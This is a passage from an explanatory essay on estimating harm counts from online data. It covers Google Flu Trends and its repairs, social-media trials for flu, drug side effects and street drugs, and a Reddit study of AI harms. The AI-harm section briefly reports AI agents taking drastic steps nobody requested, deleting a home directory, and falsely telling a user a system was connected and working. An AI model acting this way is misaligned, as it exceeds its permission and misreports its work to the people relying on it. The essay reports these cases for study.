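| ElasticNet | −0.81 | +1.30 | 1.13 |
| BSTS | −1.89 | +1.75 | 1.67 |

For the week of January 13, the retrained model estimated 8.21% and ElasticNet 5.82%, while the official figure was 4.52%. Retraining therefore removed about 39% of the live model's error, and ElasticNet removed about 78%. Google published the estimates but not these reductions, which are calculated from the published figures.

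The weekly errors are more informative than the totals. The retrained model was almost exactly right in the week of December 23, but three weeks later it was 3.69 points too high. Old training data can explain a constant overestimate, which retraining seems to have fixed, but not a gap that opened in three weeks. A change made to the search page a year earlier can't explain the gap either, because it should have inflated the December estimate too. A news scare fits the January gap better. Some of the gap may also come from the official data. ILI is a share of all visits, and people put off routine appointments over Christmas, which would raise the official December figure.

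Re-fitting corrected the height of the curve much better than its timing. ILINet peaked in the week of December 23, but every model in the table peaked in January, at least two weeks late. ElasticNet's estimate for the December 23 week was also too low.

The table gives training years only for the retrained model. If Google fitted ElasticNet to part of the winter of 2012–13, its small January error partly reflects a fit to known answers. The paper also proposes damping queries during heavy news coverage but doesn't make clear whether the ElasticNet column includes this, so the 78% may not be due to ElasticNet alone. The engineers compared the models over only five weeks, after they had seen how the season went.

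### The repaired service and its end

Google updated its model for the 2013–14 season. Lazer and colleagues understood the new model to use ElasticNet and damp news spikes, whereas Health Data Management's *How Accurate is Google Flu Trends?* describes a retrained model that still used the original method. Outsiders had little chance of finding out which account was right. When Lazer and colleagues examined Google's files of past estimates, they found that the file labelled as the 2009 model held the 2008 model's results. They could confirm this only because the Internet Archive had saved an older copy of the site.

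The new model did better, but its estimate for the peak of the season was still about 30% above CDC's figure, and it was too high in 23 of 31 weeks. In the six weeks with estimates from both models, the new estimates were on average 12% lower than the old ones and otherwise moved in much the same way. Lazer and colleagues therefore could not tell whether Google had found a better relation between searches and flu or had just scaled its estimates down.

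They also saw that damping, which discounts searches whenever there is a lot of flu news, could make the model underestimate flu in a season with both heavy coverage and a lot of illness. Such a season is plausible because newspapers write more about flu when more people have it.

When GFT's estimate was too high one week, it tended to be too high the next, so anyone who knew the recent errors could have reduced the next one. Over the first 30 weeks, GFT's average error was 0.211 percentage points, compared with 0.233 for a model using only older official figures and the time of year. A model that combined these with GFT and GFT's recent errors had an average error of 0.085. With so few weeks, none of these differences was statistically significant, but the combined model did significantly better across the regions.

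Google took this advice in October 2014, when *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) announced another model for the United States. The new model "takes official CDC flu data into account as the flu season progresses" (quoted in The New York Times, *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data*, 2014). Lazer called the change "great" but asked to see at least some of the search terms. Besides commercial caution, Google had another reason to keep the terms secret. Copeland and colleagues expected that publishing them would lead people to search for them, which would spoil the estimates.

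The last model ran for one season. Kandula and Shaman found that its regional estimates were not markedly better than those of earlier versions. On August 20, 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would stop maintaining its own site and instead give the search data to Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and CDC's influenza division to build their own models. The notice gives no other reason for the closure.

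### Re-fitting every week

Researchers outside Google had by then tested a model that they re-fitted every week. In *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends?*, Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014) took the 100 queries that had best matched ILI before the spring of 2009 and used Lasso to give each its own weight. They estimated each week's weights from all the official figures that would have been available at the time, which ended two weeks earlier. They didn't remove irrelevant queries by hand, but Lasso gave "st louis cardinals spring training" a weight of nearly zero.

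For the 2012–13 season, the re-fitted models had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.9 percentage points, against 2.2 for GFT. They put the peak at 7.7%, still above the CDC's 6.1% but much closer than GFT's estimate. Two weeks later, when the official figures showed that this was too high, re-fitting changed the weights so that searches for "flu incubation" lowered the estimate and searches for "flu symptoms" counted for more. Google's own model changed only when its engineers revised it. In the first wave of 2009, which GFT had missed, the weekly model was closer than GFT to the official figure in 17 of 18 weeks.

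Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, added the history of flu itself. ARGO stands for "autoregression with Google search data", and autoregression means predicting a series from its own past values. The equation is

y(t) = μ + Σ αⱼ y(t − j) + Σ βᵢ Xᵢ(t) + ε

- y(t) is the logit of the official ILI percentage in week t.
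- The first sum covers the 52 weeks before t, each with its own weight αⱼ. Last week's figure says a lot about this week's, and the figure from a year ago adds the effect of the season.
- The second sum covers 100 search terms. Xᵢ(t) is the logarithm of the search volume for term i in week t, and βᵢ is its weight.
- μ is a constant and ε the error.

Each week, when CDC publishes a new figure, ARGO adds that week to its training data and drops the oldest, so that it always uses the latest two years (104 weeks). It re-estimates all the weights, then puts this week's searches into the equation to estimate the week that CDC has not yet reported. Since there are 152 weights and only 104 weeks of data, ARGO needs the Lasso penalty to choose among them. On average, it used just 14 of the 100 search terms at a time.

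Yang and colleagues compared the average error of several methods with that of the crude rule from the previous section, which repeats last week's official figure. In the table, 1 means the same average error as the crude rule, and lower is better. The middle column shows results for a model that uses only the last three official figures.

| Period | GFT | Official figures only | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
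| 2009 pandemic | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 2010–11 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 2011–12 | 3.28 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2012–13 | 5.03 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 2013–14 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 2014–15 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

In the winter of 2012–13, GFT's average error was about 1.6 percentage points, five times that of the crude rule. ARGO's average error was about 0.2 points. GFT's good score for 2009 is less trustworthy because Google fitted its revised model to part of that period.

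ARGO was still wrong in some important weeks. At the start of the 2009 outbreak, in the week ending May 2, its estimate was too low because past flu levels pulled it toward what was normal for the season. A week later, once the new official figure was available, ARGO shifted weight from past flu levels to searches. In 2012–13, the surge in searches caused errors in ARGO as well as GFT, though ARGO placed the peak only one week off, compared with about four for GFT. Re-fitting shortens errors but doesn't prevent the first one, and in a new outbreak a warning is most useful in the first week.

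Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, asked how much GFT's estimates add for someone who already has last week's official figure. They re-fitted a model every week from January 2010 to September 2013, once with GFT and once without it. GFT reduced the average error by 16.0% when the model used the previous 32 weeks of data, by 21.3% with 16 weeks and by 52.7% with 4. The model with GFT still had its smallest typical error with 32 weeks. The reduction was largest with 4 weeks because the model without GFT became much worse with so little data.

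Kandula and Shaman corrected GFT's estimates after the fact. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and gave it the latest three official figures and the latest four GFT estimates. Leaving out 2012–13, the average squared error fell by 44%, which after taking square roots is a reduction of about a quarter in the typical error. For 2012–13, they report a reduction of 80% in their summary and 89% in their results table.

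In that season, corrected GFT did worse than a forecast from the incomplete official figures, with an average squared error of 0.617 against 0.431. In the other seasons taken together, corrected GFT did better, at 0.215 against 0.301. Searches improved the estimates in ordinary years, but in the year of the great surge a health department would have done better to ignore them, even after correction.

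### When to correct a model and when to replace it

Re-fitting a regression on 100 search terms costs almost nothing. Large AI models are expensive to retrain, so their owners have to decide when it is worth it. Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2025), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, compare three options. The owner can retain the model as it is. The owner can recalibrate it, by which they mean leaving the model alone and using a small set of fresh, checked cases to estimate a correction for its output. Or the owner can refit it, training it again from scratch on new data. (Elsewhere in the GFT literature, recalibration covers any regular re-estimation, including ARGO's.)

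They score each option by

−(expected error) − (λ/2) × (variance from sampling) − (θ/2) × (variance from unknown drift)

The numbers λ and θ measure how much the owner dislikes each kind of uncertainty. Recalibration uses little of the budget, but nobody knows beforehand how far the relation has drifted since the last check, so a high θ makes recalibration less attractive. Refitting removes that doubt but uses up part of the budget. In an example with Australian electricity, recalibration was the better choice until two states joined their power grids and the relation between price and demand changed abruptly, after which refitting was better.

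Hoffman and colleagues then applied the method to GFT, using only data from before each decision. In 2008, nearly every combination of λ and θ led the method to keep the model. In 2009, the combinations were split evenly between recalibrating and refitting. By 2011, more than a year before the worst overestimate, almost all led to refitting. Because Google's real costs are unknown, the researchers assumed that an official data point costs twice as much as a search data point. They also examined only the region that includes New York. The exact dates therefore mean little, but the result agrees with Google's table, in which new training data alone removed over a third of the peak error.

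### Search data since GFT

Researchers have kept extending ARGO. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2019) combined national and regional searches, which reduced error for US regions by 30% compared with the best alternative tested. *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking* (2024) presents a version that groups related searches before fitting.

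Changes to the platform remain a problem for all such models. Yang and colleagues downloaded data for the same search terms from Google Trends, Google's public site for search volumes, on 25 days in April 2015 and got different numbers. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) cites a warning that figures from January 1, 2022, onward can't be compared with earlier ones because of changes to Google's data service for health researchers. A model that uses data from both periods has to treat them as different measures, even if people's search habits stayed the same.

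COVID-19 was harder to track than flu because at first there was no past data to fit a model to. In *Tracking COVID-19 using online search*, Lampos, Majumder and colleagues (2021) therefore built an estimate without fitting it to case counts. They grouped searches by symptom and weighted each symptom by how often it occurred among 381 early British patients. To try to remove the effect of media attention, they measured the share of news coverage that was about COVID-19, estimated how much this share improved predictions of searches based on past searches alone, and reduced the search signal accordingly.

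The correction lowered the signal by an average of 16.4% in the two weeks before and after each country's peak, and by 3.3% at other times, as one would expect if worry is greatest at the peak. But it's hard to know whether 16.4% was the right amount. Coverage also rises because infections rise, so the correction may have removed some of the signal from real illness. The corrected signal had a correlation of 0.83 with confirmed cases (leaving out South Africa) once the cases were moved about 17 days earlier. But a correlation can't confirm the level, and testing was patchy at the time.

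A correction of that size would not have fixed GFT's estimate either. Google would have had to cut its estimate for mid-January 2013 by 57% to match the CDC's figure. Cutting it by 16.4% would have left it at 8.8%, still almost twice the CDC's figure. News coverage may have influenced searches about COVID-19 in 2020 and flu in 2013 to different degrees, but no one could have found that out without an official count.

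In the later version of *Learning from pandemics*, Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) deal with attention by choosing better search terms. Their idea is that searches that usually rise and fall together diverge during a pandemic. In 2009, US news coverage was heaviest in the spring, while most infections came in the autumn. They grouped 42 flu terms by the shape of their search volume over the pandemic, without using case counts. Searches for one group of terms peaked in the spring and then faded. Searches for another group, of nine terms, had a sharp peak early in 2009 and a broader rise later.

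They then used each group to estimate seasonal flu from 2013 on. The group of nine terms matched or beat the full list in five of six test periods. It explained 90% to 97% of the variation in cases, while random sets of nine terms averaged 56% to 81%. Lasso did about as well but picked different terms from season to season. For COVID-19, they re-fitted the model on a moving 12-week window and, like ARGO, included recent case numbers. The same approach helped there too, though less, and some terms, such as "loss of smell", became less useful as the pandemic went on.

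### The official figure behind every repair

None of the weekly flu models includes a variable for news coverage or suggested searches. Re-fitting their weights to the new figure CDC published each week corrected their estimates in 2013, even though no one had settled why GFT had failed. The method of Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues sorts search terms into groups without case data, but it still needs case numbers to determine which group to trust and to convert searches into an estimate.

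The earlier example of 1,000 harmed AI users shows what happens when that figure is missing. In the first month they write 20 posts, so a model fitted to that month counts each post as 50 harmed people. Then a news story makes them twice as likely to post, so they write 40 posts and the model estimates 2,000 harmed people. If a clinic reports that there were still 1,000, re-fitting lowers the ratio to 25 people per post, and the next estimate is right. If nobody reports the actual number, the model keeps estimating 2,000 for as long as people post at the new rate.

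Researchers without a reference series have to identify the cause of a change and measure it separately, which Google and its critics failed to do for GFT. They can count news stories, but a change in a company's software is harder to measure because the company may not announce it and outsiders can't see how many extra searches or posts it caused. When a country had too few cases to fit a model, Lampos and colleagues also tried fitting one in Italy, where the epidemic was further along, and applying it to that country. This method requires at least one place that already counts cases.

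## Trials of social-media posts where the true count was known

Unlike a search for flu, a post often shows whether its writer is ill. Someone who writes "I hope I don't get the flu" doesn't have it, and a program that recognised such posts could discard them without waiting for an official figure. Researchers have tried this with flu, the side effects of medicines and new street drugs, for which separate counts existed.

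### Flu tweets in the winter of 2012–13

*National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* (Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, 2013) describes a system built before the 2012–13 flu season and run throughout it. That season, GFT's estimate reached more than twice the official figure. The system had been trained only on tweets from earlier winters, so the season tested it on new data.

Twitter offered researchers two free streams, each capped at 1% of all tweets. One was a random sample. The other held only tweets with at least one of 269 health words that the team had chosen, so far more of it was relevant. The health tweets passed through three filters:

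1. A support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples, picked out the tweets that were really about health. It had 90% precision and 32% recall.
2. A logistic regression, which turns weights for words and phrases into a probability, picked out those about flu (67% precision, 87% recall).
3. Another logistic regression separated reports of an infection from tweets that only showed awareness of flu (74% precision, 87% recall).

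If the three filters make their mistakes independently, only about 24% of real flu reports get through all of them. Losing the rest has little effect on a trend as long as that share stays the same, and Twitter had plenty of tweets. The team could then work out the user's location for 22% of the tweets, mostly from profiles. It divided the number of infection tweets each week by the size of that week's random sample, much as GFT divided flu searches by all searches.

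The weekly share of infection tweets in the United States had a correlation of 0.93 with ILINet's figures, compared with 0.75 for a simple count of tweets containing flu keywords. New York City's health department ran a blind evaluation against its own record of emergency department visits for flu-like illness, and the correlations were 0.88 for infection tweets and 0.72 for the keyword count. In the 13 weeks when national flu levels changed most, the infection tweets moved in the right direction 11 times. The keyword count did so 6 times, no better than chance.

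The keyword count went wrong when flu was in the news. It jumped in early December, when CDC issued a press release about flu, again around New Year, when many outlets ran stories about the epidemic, and again when CDC held a press conference on April 5 about a bird flu virus in China. Each time, the infection count rose slightly or not at all. The April jump is the clearest example because the news was about an outbreak on another continent.

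This is good evidence that a filter can remove short bursts of chatter, but much weaker evidence that tweets would have given the right level of flu that winter. GFT's estimates had a correlation of about 0.95 with ILINet that season, slightly higher than Twitter's. Broniatowski and colleagues also report an average error, but only after scaling each series so that its weekly values add up to 1. Doubling every weekly estimate would therefore not change the error. On that scale an average week is about 0.029, and the error was 0.0046 for infection tweets, 55% lower than the 0.0102 for keywords (the paper gives 45%).

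Any two curves that rise and fall once in a winter will correlate to some extent, so the team removed the seasonal shape by looking at how much each week's change differed from the previous week's. After this adjustment, the infection tweets correlated with the official series at 0.82 and the keyword count at 0.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence for the filter therefore comes mainly from the seasonal curve and the three news spikes.

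Tweets rose and fell in the same weeks as visits to doctors, not earlier. Their only advantage was that researchers could read them up to two weeks before CDC published its figures. One good winter also doesn't show that the filter would keep working. Broniatowski and colleagues note that keyword counts had also matched CDC's data during the 2009 pandemic, then did much worse in later seasons.

### Side effects of medicines

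Drug side effects are harder to recognise than flu, and in that respect they are closer to AI harms. People with flu usually know they are ill, but a patient who develops a rash may not suspect a new pill. Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from patients, doctors and drug companies, but by one estimate as many as 96% of cases never reach them. WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2017, tested whether social media could supply the missing reports.

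The project's main trial, *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018), looked back at Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015. It used two reference sets of known side effects, with a date for each effect. The first contained 200 safety signals that the project had validated, and the second contained 62 changes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had made to drug labels. Together the sets covered 75 drugs. The team retrieved 4.3 million posts about the drugs in the first set and 2.0 million about those in the second.

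A program extracted the drugs and symptoms from each post, and the team then looked for pairs that occurred together unusually often. One of its measures was the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (a / n) ÷ (b / m)

Here a is the number of posts about the drug that mention the symptom, n is the number of all posts about the drug, and b and m are the same counts for the other drugs. If 30 of 1,000 posts about one drug mention a rash, and 100 of 10,000 posts about other drugs do, the ratio is 3. The ratio cancels out a general increase in talk about medicines, but not the extra posts prompted by a news story linking one drug with one symptom.

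Caster and colleagues found that social-media posts distinguished real side effects from false ones about as well as guessing. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a real side effect gets a higher score than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Social media scored between 0.47 and 0.53, whichever method and reference set they used. The same methods scored between 0.55 and 0.69, modestly better than guessing, when applied to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of reported side effects.

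Social media gave an alert before the reference date for at most 31 of the 200 signals and 4 of the 62 label changes, compared with 66 and 17 for VigiBase. The 31 early alerts are of little use, because a method that scores false pairs as highly as real ones would raise about as many false alarms. Caster and colleagues advised against using social media in this way if it would take away from other safety work.

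*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2024 review of 60 studies, criticises the trial for finding symptoms mainly by matching strings of text, a very basic method even then. WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report* gives this objection some support. The program recognised twice as many side effects after the project added the wording of old VigiBase reports to its dictionary. A better classifier would probably have done better than chance, though the trial can't show by how much. The project also found a few areas where posts might help, including "skin discomfort", "drug tolerance" and "elevated mood", but it picked these out after seeing the results, so some may be due to luck.

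Pierce, Bouri and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Facebook and Twitter Monitoring to Detect Safety Signals*, relied much more on human readers. For each of ten safety problems that the FDA had identified between 2011 and 2014, they searched public posts from the two years before. As controls, they added six pairs of a product and an effect that its label did not list.

The researchers found 935,246 posts that named one of the products. After they removed spam and exact duplicates, a classifier picked out 98,252 that resembled reports of a side effect. Curators spent three months on these and found 13 that seemed to match one of the pairs. An outside medical reviewer accepted six of the 13 as at least possible cases. None of the six concerned a control pair, so there were no false alarms at the end, but they covered only two of the ten problems.

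Four posts were from people taking dronedarone, a heart drug, who described symptoms consistent with inflamed blood vessels. The earliest came five months after the FDA received its first report, but 16 months before the agency recognised a problem. The other two posts were about a spray sunscreen that had caught fire on someone's skin. The first appeared on June 1, 2012, 18 days before the FDA received any report.

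The two sunscreen posts are the only case in this trial in which social media came first, and neither was by the person who was burned. A local television station ran the story on June 3, and 163 posts followed within a week. The warning was correct, but most of the posts may have resulted from one accident, and using their number to estimate the number of burns would have given a badly wrong answer.

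Serious harms may also be scarce on patient forums. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews on a patient website with reports to the FDA. For muscle pain with atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, 2.5% of the reviews and 38.2% of the FDA reports described a serious event.

Searches have nearly the opposite weakness. *Validation of new signal detection methods for web query log data* tested whether searches could reveal drug side effects. Filtered searches picked up 80% of the signals that standard methods found in the FDA's reports, but also raised many false alarms. A post contains more information than a search, but many people who search for a symptom never post about it.

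### New street drugs on Reddit

Chemists keep altering banned drugs to make new ones, and toxicologists often don't test for a new drug until they have heard of it. Users talk about these drugs on Reddit, often by their chemical names. Barenholtz, Krotulski and colleagues (2021) counted mentions of eight such drugs on Reddit's drug forums between 2013 and 2020 and compared the counts with toxicology results from US forensic investigations.

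Seven of the eight drugs appeared on Reddit before they turned up in a poisoning. For five of them, mentions rose shortly before positive tests did. For carfentanil, an opioid, and flualprazolam, a sedative, positive tests peaked before mentions. The eighth drug, 5F-MDMB-PICA, a synthetic form of cannabis, did not appear on Reddit first. Galoustian (2022), in *Online Forums Like Reddit Could Work as Drug Use Early Warning System*, reports that the researchers attributed this to people usually calling it "K2" or "Spice".

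These results are much better than WEB-RADR's, but the test was easier because it was retrospective and the researchers chose drugs that were already notorious for harming people. To count false alarms fairly, they would also need to include drugs that Reddit users discussed but that never caused trouble. *Monitoring new psychoactive substances* has the same limitation, since its 15 drugs had all gone through a European risk assessment. Nine of them appeared on an online forum before, or at the same time as, the first notification to the EU's early warning system.

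According to Forensic Magazine's *Study: Social Media Can Predict NPS Use, Trends*, exposures to new psychoactive substances typically peaked fairly soon after social-media mentions of them did. That order could help a health department prepare, but the department can't recognise a peak in mentions until it has passed.

Part of Reddit's lead may come from the laboratories, which can't record a drug until they test for it. Where they could, the researchers re-examined older data to find when each drug had actually appeared. This kind of lead is still valuable for a warning system, because laboratories can use Reddit posts to decide what to test for next.

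The study was part of the National Drug Early Warning System (NDEWS), a federally funded American project that follows about 80 drug forums on Reddit and issues alerts. NDEWS (2022) reported that dozens of mentions of one synthetic cannabis drug in 2020 had come from a handful of commenters, so counting posts would have overstated the number of people discussing it. On July 11, 2025, the project issued an alert about ketamine contaminated with fentanyl (NDEWS, 2025). Reddit users described being nearby when people fatally overdosed, particularly at music festivals, and said that contaminated ketamine was hard to recognise by its look or effects. Their posts are a good reason to test samples, but can't establish that the ketamine contained fentanyl.

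Sompalle, Perrone and colleagues (2026), in *Insights About Nitazene Use From Self-reported Experiences on Reddit*, collected 31,638 mentions of nitazenes, opioids that can be far stronger than fentanyl. The monthly average rose from 197 in 2019–2021 to 584 in 2022–2024. New Reddit rules forced the researchers to change how they collected data in April 2024. This could have distorted the later average, but it can't explain the start of the rise, which came in 2022 for posts and 2023 for comments. They did not compare the monthly counts with toxicology results, so they conclude only that the increase may reflect more use or more interest.

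The researchers also read 293 mentions more closely and found details that a doctor could use, none of which depend on the monthly count. Three posters said that withdrawal began within a few hours, earlier than with other opioids, which matched a health alert from Philadelphia. Others described counterfeit prescription pills that contained nitazenes.

### Waldo and harms from cannabis

Like AI products, cannabis products are widely used, and official safety reports capture few of their harms. In *Waldo*, Desai, Tiyyala and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find posts about bad experiences with cannabis products. They started with 10,000 Reddit posts that human readers had already labelled, 335 of which described a possible harm.

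The team reports that Waldo was 99.7% accurate on these posts. A program that flagged nothing would have been about 96.7% accurate, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. A simpler model based on word counts reached 97.0% while missing 293 of the 335 harm posts. Waldo missed 12 and wrongly flagged 22 other posts, which gives a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 93.6%. But these counts cover all 335 harm posts, so they seem to include posts Waldo was trained on.

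The researchers then ran Waldo on 437,132 older posts from 20 other cannabis forums, and it flagged 28,832. They checked 250 of these by hand and confirmed 215, or 86%. If that rate holds for all the flagged posts, about 4,000 were false alarms. The check covered only flagged posts, so recall on the new forums is unknown. Richard Lomotey, an information technology researcher who was not involved, warned in Science News' *Can AI spot harmful health side effects on social media?* that such a tool may not work as well even on a very similar task.

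This trial had no reference series and didn't measure lead time. It shows that a model can save readers a lot of work, because finding rare posts by hand would mean reading every post. It can't show whether cannabis was harming more people in one year than in another.

The number of harms a study finds also depends heavily on how it defines harm. Waldo flagged 6.6% of the posts it scanned. *Transformer-Based Topic Modeling*, a 2026 study of 27 cannabis forums, counted only experiences that users said had required medical attention. It found 1,177 among 1,795,478 posts and comments, or 0.07%, about a hundredth of Waldo's rate. The forums and years differed, and comments are shorter than posts, but most of the gap probably comes from the definition. Emergency room visits also leave hospital records, so someone could in principle check the narrower count against them.

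### Why some trials worked

| Trial | Reference series | Lead | False alarms | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski and colleagues, flu | ILINet and New York emergency visits | None over illness; up to two weeks over CDC's reports | 26% at the last filter, on labelled tweets | Forward |
| Caster and colleagues, side effects | 200 safety signals and 62 label changes | Early for at best 16% and 6% | Real and false pairs scored alike | Looked back |
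| Pierce and colleagues, side effects | FDA reports on ten problems | 18 days, for one problem | None among six control pairs | Looked back |
| Barenholtz and colleagues, street drugs | Toxicology results for eight drugs | Seven drugs mentioned first | Unknown; all eight drugs were harmful | Looked back |
| Desai and colleagues, cannabis | None | Unknown | 14% of flagged posts | Looked back |

First-person reports, a narrow definition and human follow-up each help, but none of them separates the trials that worked from those that didn't.

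The flu system separated posts about actual infections from posts that only showed awareness of flu. Its human labellers had also marked whether each infection was the writer's own or someone else's, but the final filters ignored that distinction, so second-hand reports were kept. The sunscreen posts were also second-hand. Such posts can inflate a count, because many people can describe the same accident, but they are often good enough for an alarm.

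WEB-RADR failed even though it used a narrow definition, looking for specific drugs paired with specific symptoms. A narrow definition can also cause a search to miss relevant posts. The search for 5F-MDMB-PICA failed because it used a name for the drug that most users did not. Pierce and colleagues found three posts by people who had reacted badly to ziprasidone, an antipsychotic, before the FDA recognised a serious allergic reaction to it. They had to exclude the posts because "severely allergic" was too vague to match the diagnosis.

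Human readers removed the false alarms in that trial, but eight of the ten problems remained undetected because nobody had posted about them. The flu system worked without anyone checking individual tweets during the season because it had 104,200 infection tweets from the United States and could tolerate many mistakes. Checking individual posts matters most when an alarm is based on only a few of them.

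A more consistent feature of the successes is that writers could tell for themselves what had happened. People know when they have a fever, and users of new drugs often know what they bought. Few patients could identify a raised blood-clotting measure or a rare disease of the gut, two of the problems that Pierce and colleagues failed to find. WEB-RADR's possible niches, such as skin discomfort and elevated mood, also fit this pattern. Carfentanil fits too, because the toxicology tests peaked first and dealers can mix it into other opioids without the buyer knowing.

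Priapism, a painful and lasting erection, is at least one exception. It is hard to overlook, yet the readers found no convincing report of it among a great many posts about methylphenidate, a stimulant better known as Ritalin. It may have been too rare, or too embarrassing to post about. A harm will appear in posts only if people are willing to write about it as well as able to recognise it.

AI harms differ widely in whether people notice them and whether they are willing to disclose them. The user whose coding agent deleted a home directory knew at once what had happened and had little reason to hide it. Someone who follows wrong tax advice from a chatbot may learn of the mistake a year later or never, and a person ashamed of depending on an AI companion may tell nobody. Separating posts about experience from posts about awareness is also harder for AI harms than for flu. Rowe and colleagues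 count a post about a hypothetical harm if the writer clearly expresses dread, so their filter would keep some posts of the kind the flu system discarded.

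## What Reddit-based studies of AI harm have measured

Like GFT, the largest count of AI harms on Reddit comes from Google. Rowe was a student researcher at the company during the project, and the four co-authors work there. Rowe and colleagues listed the harms people describe and counted the posts about each. They had no reference series like ILINet and did not try to estimate how many people were harmed.

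### From 5.7 million posts to 47 kinds of harm

The researchers first sorted 124 posts from 90 subreddits by hand, according to whether they described an AI harm. They used these examples to write instructions for a language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which then read a sample of posts from all active subreddits for May and June 2026. The researchers dropped subreddits with fewer than 60 usable posts in those months, ranked the rest by the share of posts that described AI harm, and kept the top 1,000. They then collected these subreddits' 5.7 million posts going back to January 2025, and the final filter kept 575,000 of them.

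Gemini turned those posts into a list of harms in five steps:

1. It tagged each post with details such as who was harmed, who was using the AI tool and how serious the writer thought the harm was, then wrote a summary of two or three sentences.
2. It extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks", at about five per post.
3. It merged the concepts in batches of 200, over repeated rounds, until 43,000 were left.
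4. It arranged the 20,000 most common ones into 12 categories with 47 subcategories and wrote a definition for each.
5. It read every full post again and assigned it to each category that clearly fitted.

Human reviewers checked samples and judged 93 of 100 summaries factually right and 89% of the category labels correct, although two reviewers agreed on only 72% of the labels before discussing them. The filter was less precise than the summarizing or labeling step. The computation cost $3,515 in total, so a company or a regulator could afford to repeat it every month.

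The table shows the 12 categories, with shortened names.

| Category | Posts | Share of AI harm posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 259,820 | 45% | Minor annoyances (99,458) |
| Errors and fabrications | 94,005 | 16% | Ignored instructions (32,427) |
| Psychological distress | 82,024 | 14% | Anxiety about AI and the future (40,959) |
| Glitches and outages | 80,345 | 14% | Bugs and crashes (37,746) |
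| Platform rules and moderation | 77,704 | 14% | Harmless content blocked (24,513) |
| Privacy | 73,815 | 13% | Exposure of personal data (36,045) |
| Bias and unfairness | 70,157 | 12% | Algorithms that manage gig workers (34,023) |
| Financial harm | 65,094 | 11% | Job loss (24,336) |
| Agents and devices | 50,670 | 9% | Faulty smart devices and robots (23,241) |
| Misleading content | 45,170 | 8% | Deepfakes (14,929) |
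| Cybersecurity | 14,181 | 2% | Prompt injection and jailbreaks (3,493) |
| Intellectual property | 9,157 | 2% | Copied artistic styles (5,847) |

The shares add up to about 160% because a post can belong to several categories. They may also be somewhat too high. In eleven of the twelve categories, the subcategory counts add up exactly to the category's total, so either no post fell into two subcategories or the totals count such posts more than once.

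Most of the posts in the total describe small problems. Minor annoyances alone make up 17% of the posts, and Rowe and colleagues say that many posts about frustration describe routine problems that a company could fix in its next update. The subcategory for severe mental health crises and self-harm holds 5,393 posts, less than 1% of the total. If such posts doubled, the total would rise by less than 1%. Detecting a rise in serious harm therefore requires tracking small subcategories like this one separately, although chance and misclassification affect small counts more.

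Category names can mislead too. Nearly half of "Agents and devices" concerns things like robot vacuum cleaners and smart-home equipment, although the name suggests a count of AI systems that act without permission. There are 8,933 posts about runaway software agents.

To see what the list had missed, two of the researchers compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that academics compiled from earlier lists of AI risks. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of the catalogue's 24 entries and partly covered 8, including weapons development and AI that pursues its own goals. It did not cover concentration of power, environmental harm, or the welfare and rights of AI systems. The researchers found posts on these subjects, but too few to justify separate categories. This is unsurprising because more than 70% of the collected posts describe harm to the writer, and few people can trace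 harm they suffered to the concentration of power.

Reddit users also described harms that the MIT catalogue does not list separately. Gig workers complained about pay algorithms they could not understand, and customers found that an update had switched on the use of their data for training.

This comparison is good evidence that Reddit users talk about a wide range of AI problems. It doesn't measure how often the problems occur, because an entry counted as covered if the Reddit list had a category with a matching name and definition. The two lists are also not fully independent. Rowe and colleagues gave Gemini no existing taxonomy, but they based the tags in the first step partly on existing categories of AI incidents, and Gemini has probably read many expert lists of AI risks.

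### What rose

The monthly number of AI harm posts grew over the 18 months. Rowe and colleagues chart their trends but don't give monthly figures, so the growth can only be roughly estimated from their table of computing costs. One run processed 326,745 posts from 12 months of data, and another processed 574,757 posts from all 18 months. If the shorter run covered 2025 and used the same filter, the average rose by roughly half, from about 27,000 posts a month in 2025 to about 41,000 in the first half of 2026.

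The researchers then looked for topics that had grown faster than the total. Posts about the security and privacy of AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, when companies were releasing agents that could operate a user's computer. Some users described agents that took drastic steps nobody had asked for. Others had trouble finding out what an agent had done. One was repeatedly told that a system was connected and working, then tested it and found that the agent had never set up the back end.

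The share of AI harm posts that were about exaggerated claims for AI rose more steadily. Many of these posts came from employees whose managers had ordered them to use AI tools without understanding what the tools could do. The employees then had to work out on their own how to use the tools and correct the results. Posts about a third subject, grief over discontinued chatbots, came in spikes.

The researchers selected these case studies for their growth. Other subjects must have grown more slowly than the total, or shrunk, so a reader who sees only the three charts will overestimate how widespread the growth is.

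### Forums chosen at the end of the period

The choice of subreddits could have produced some of the growth by itself. Rowe and colleagues ranked subreddits by how much AI harm they contained in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study, and then traced the top 1,000 back through the earlier months.

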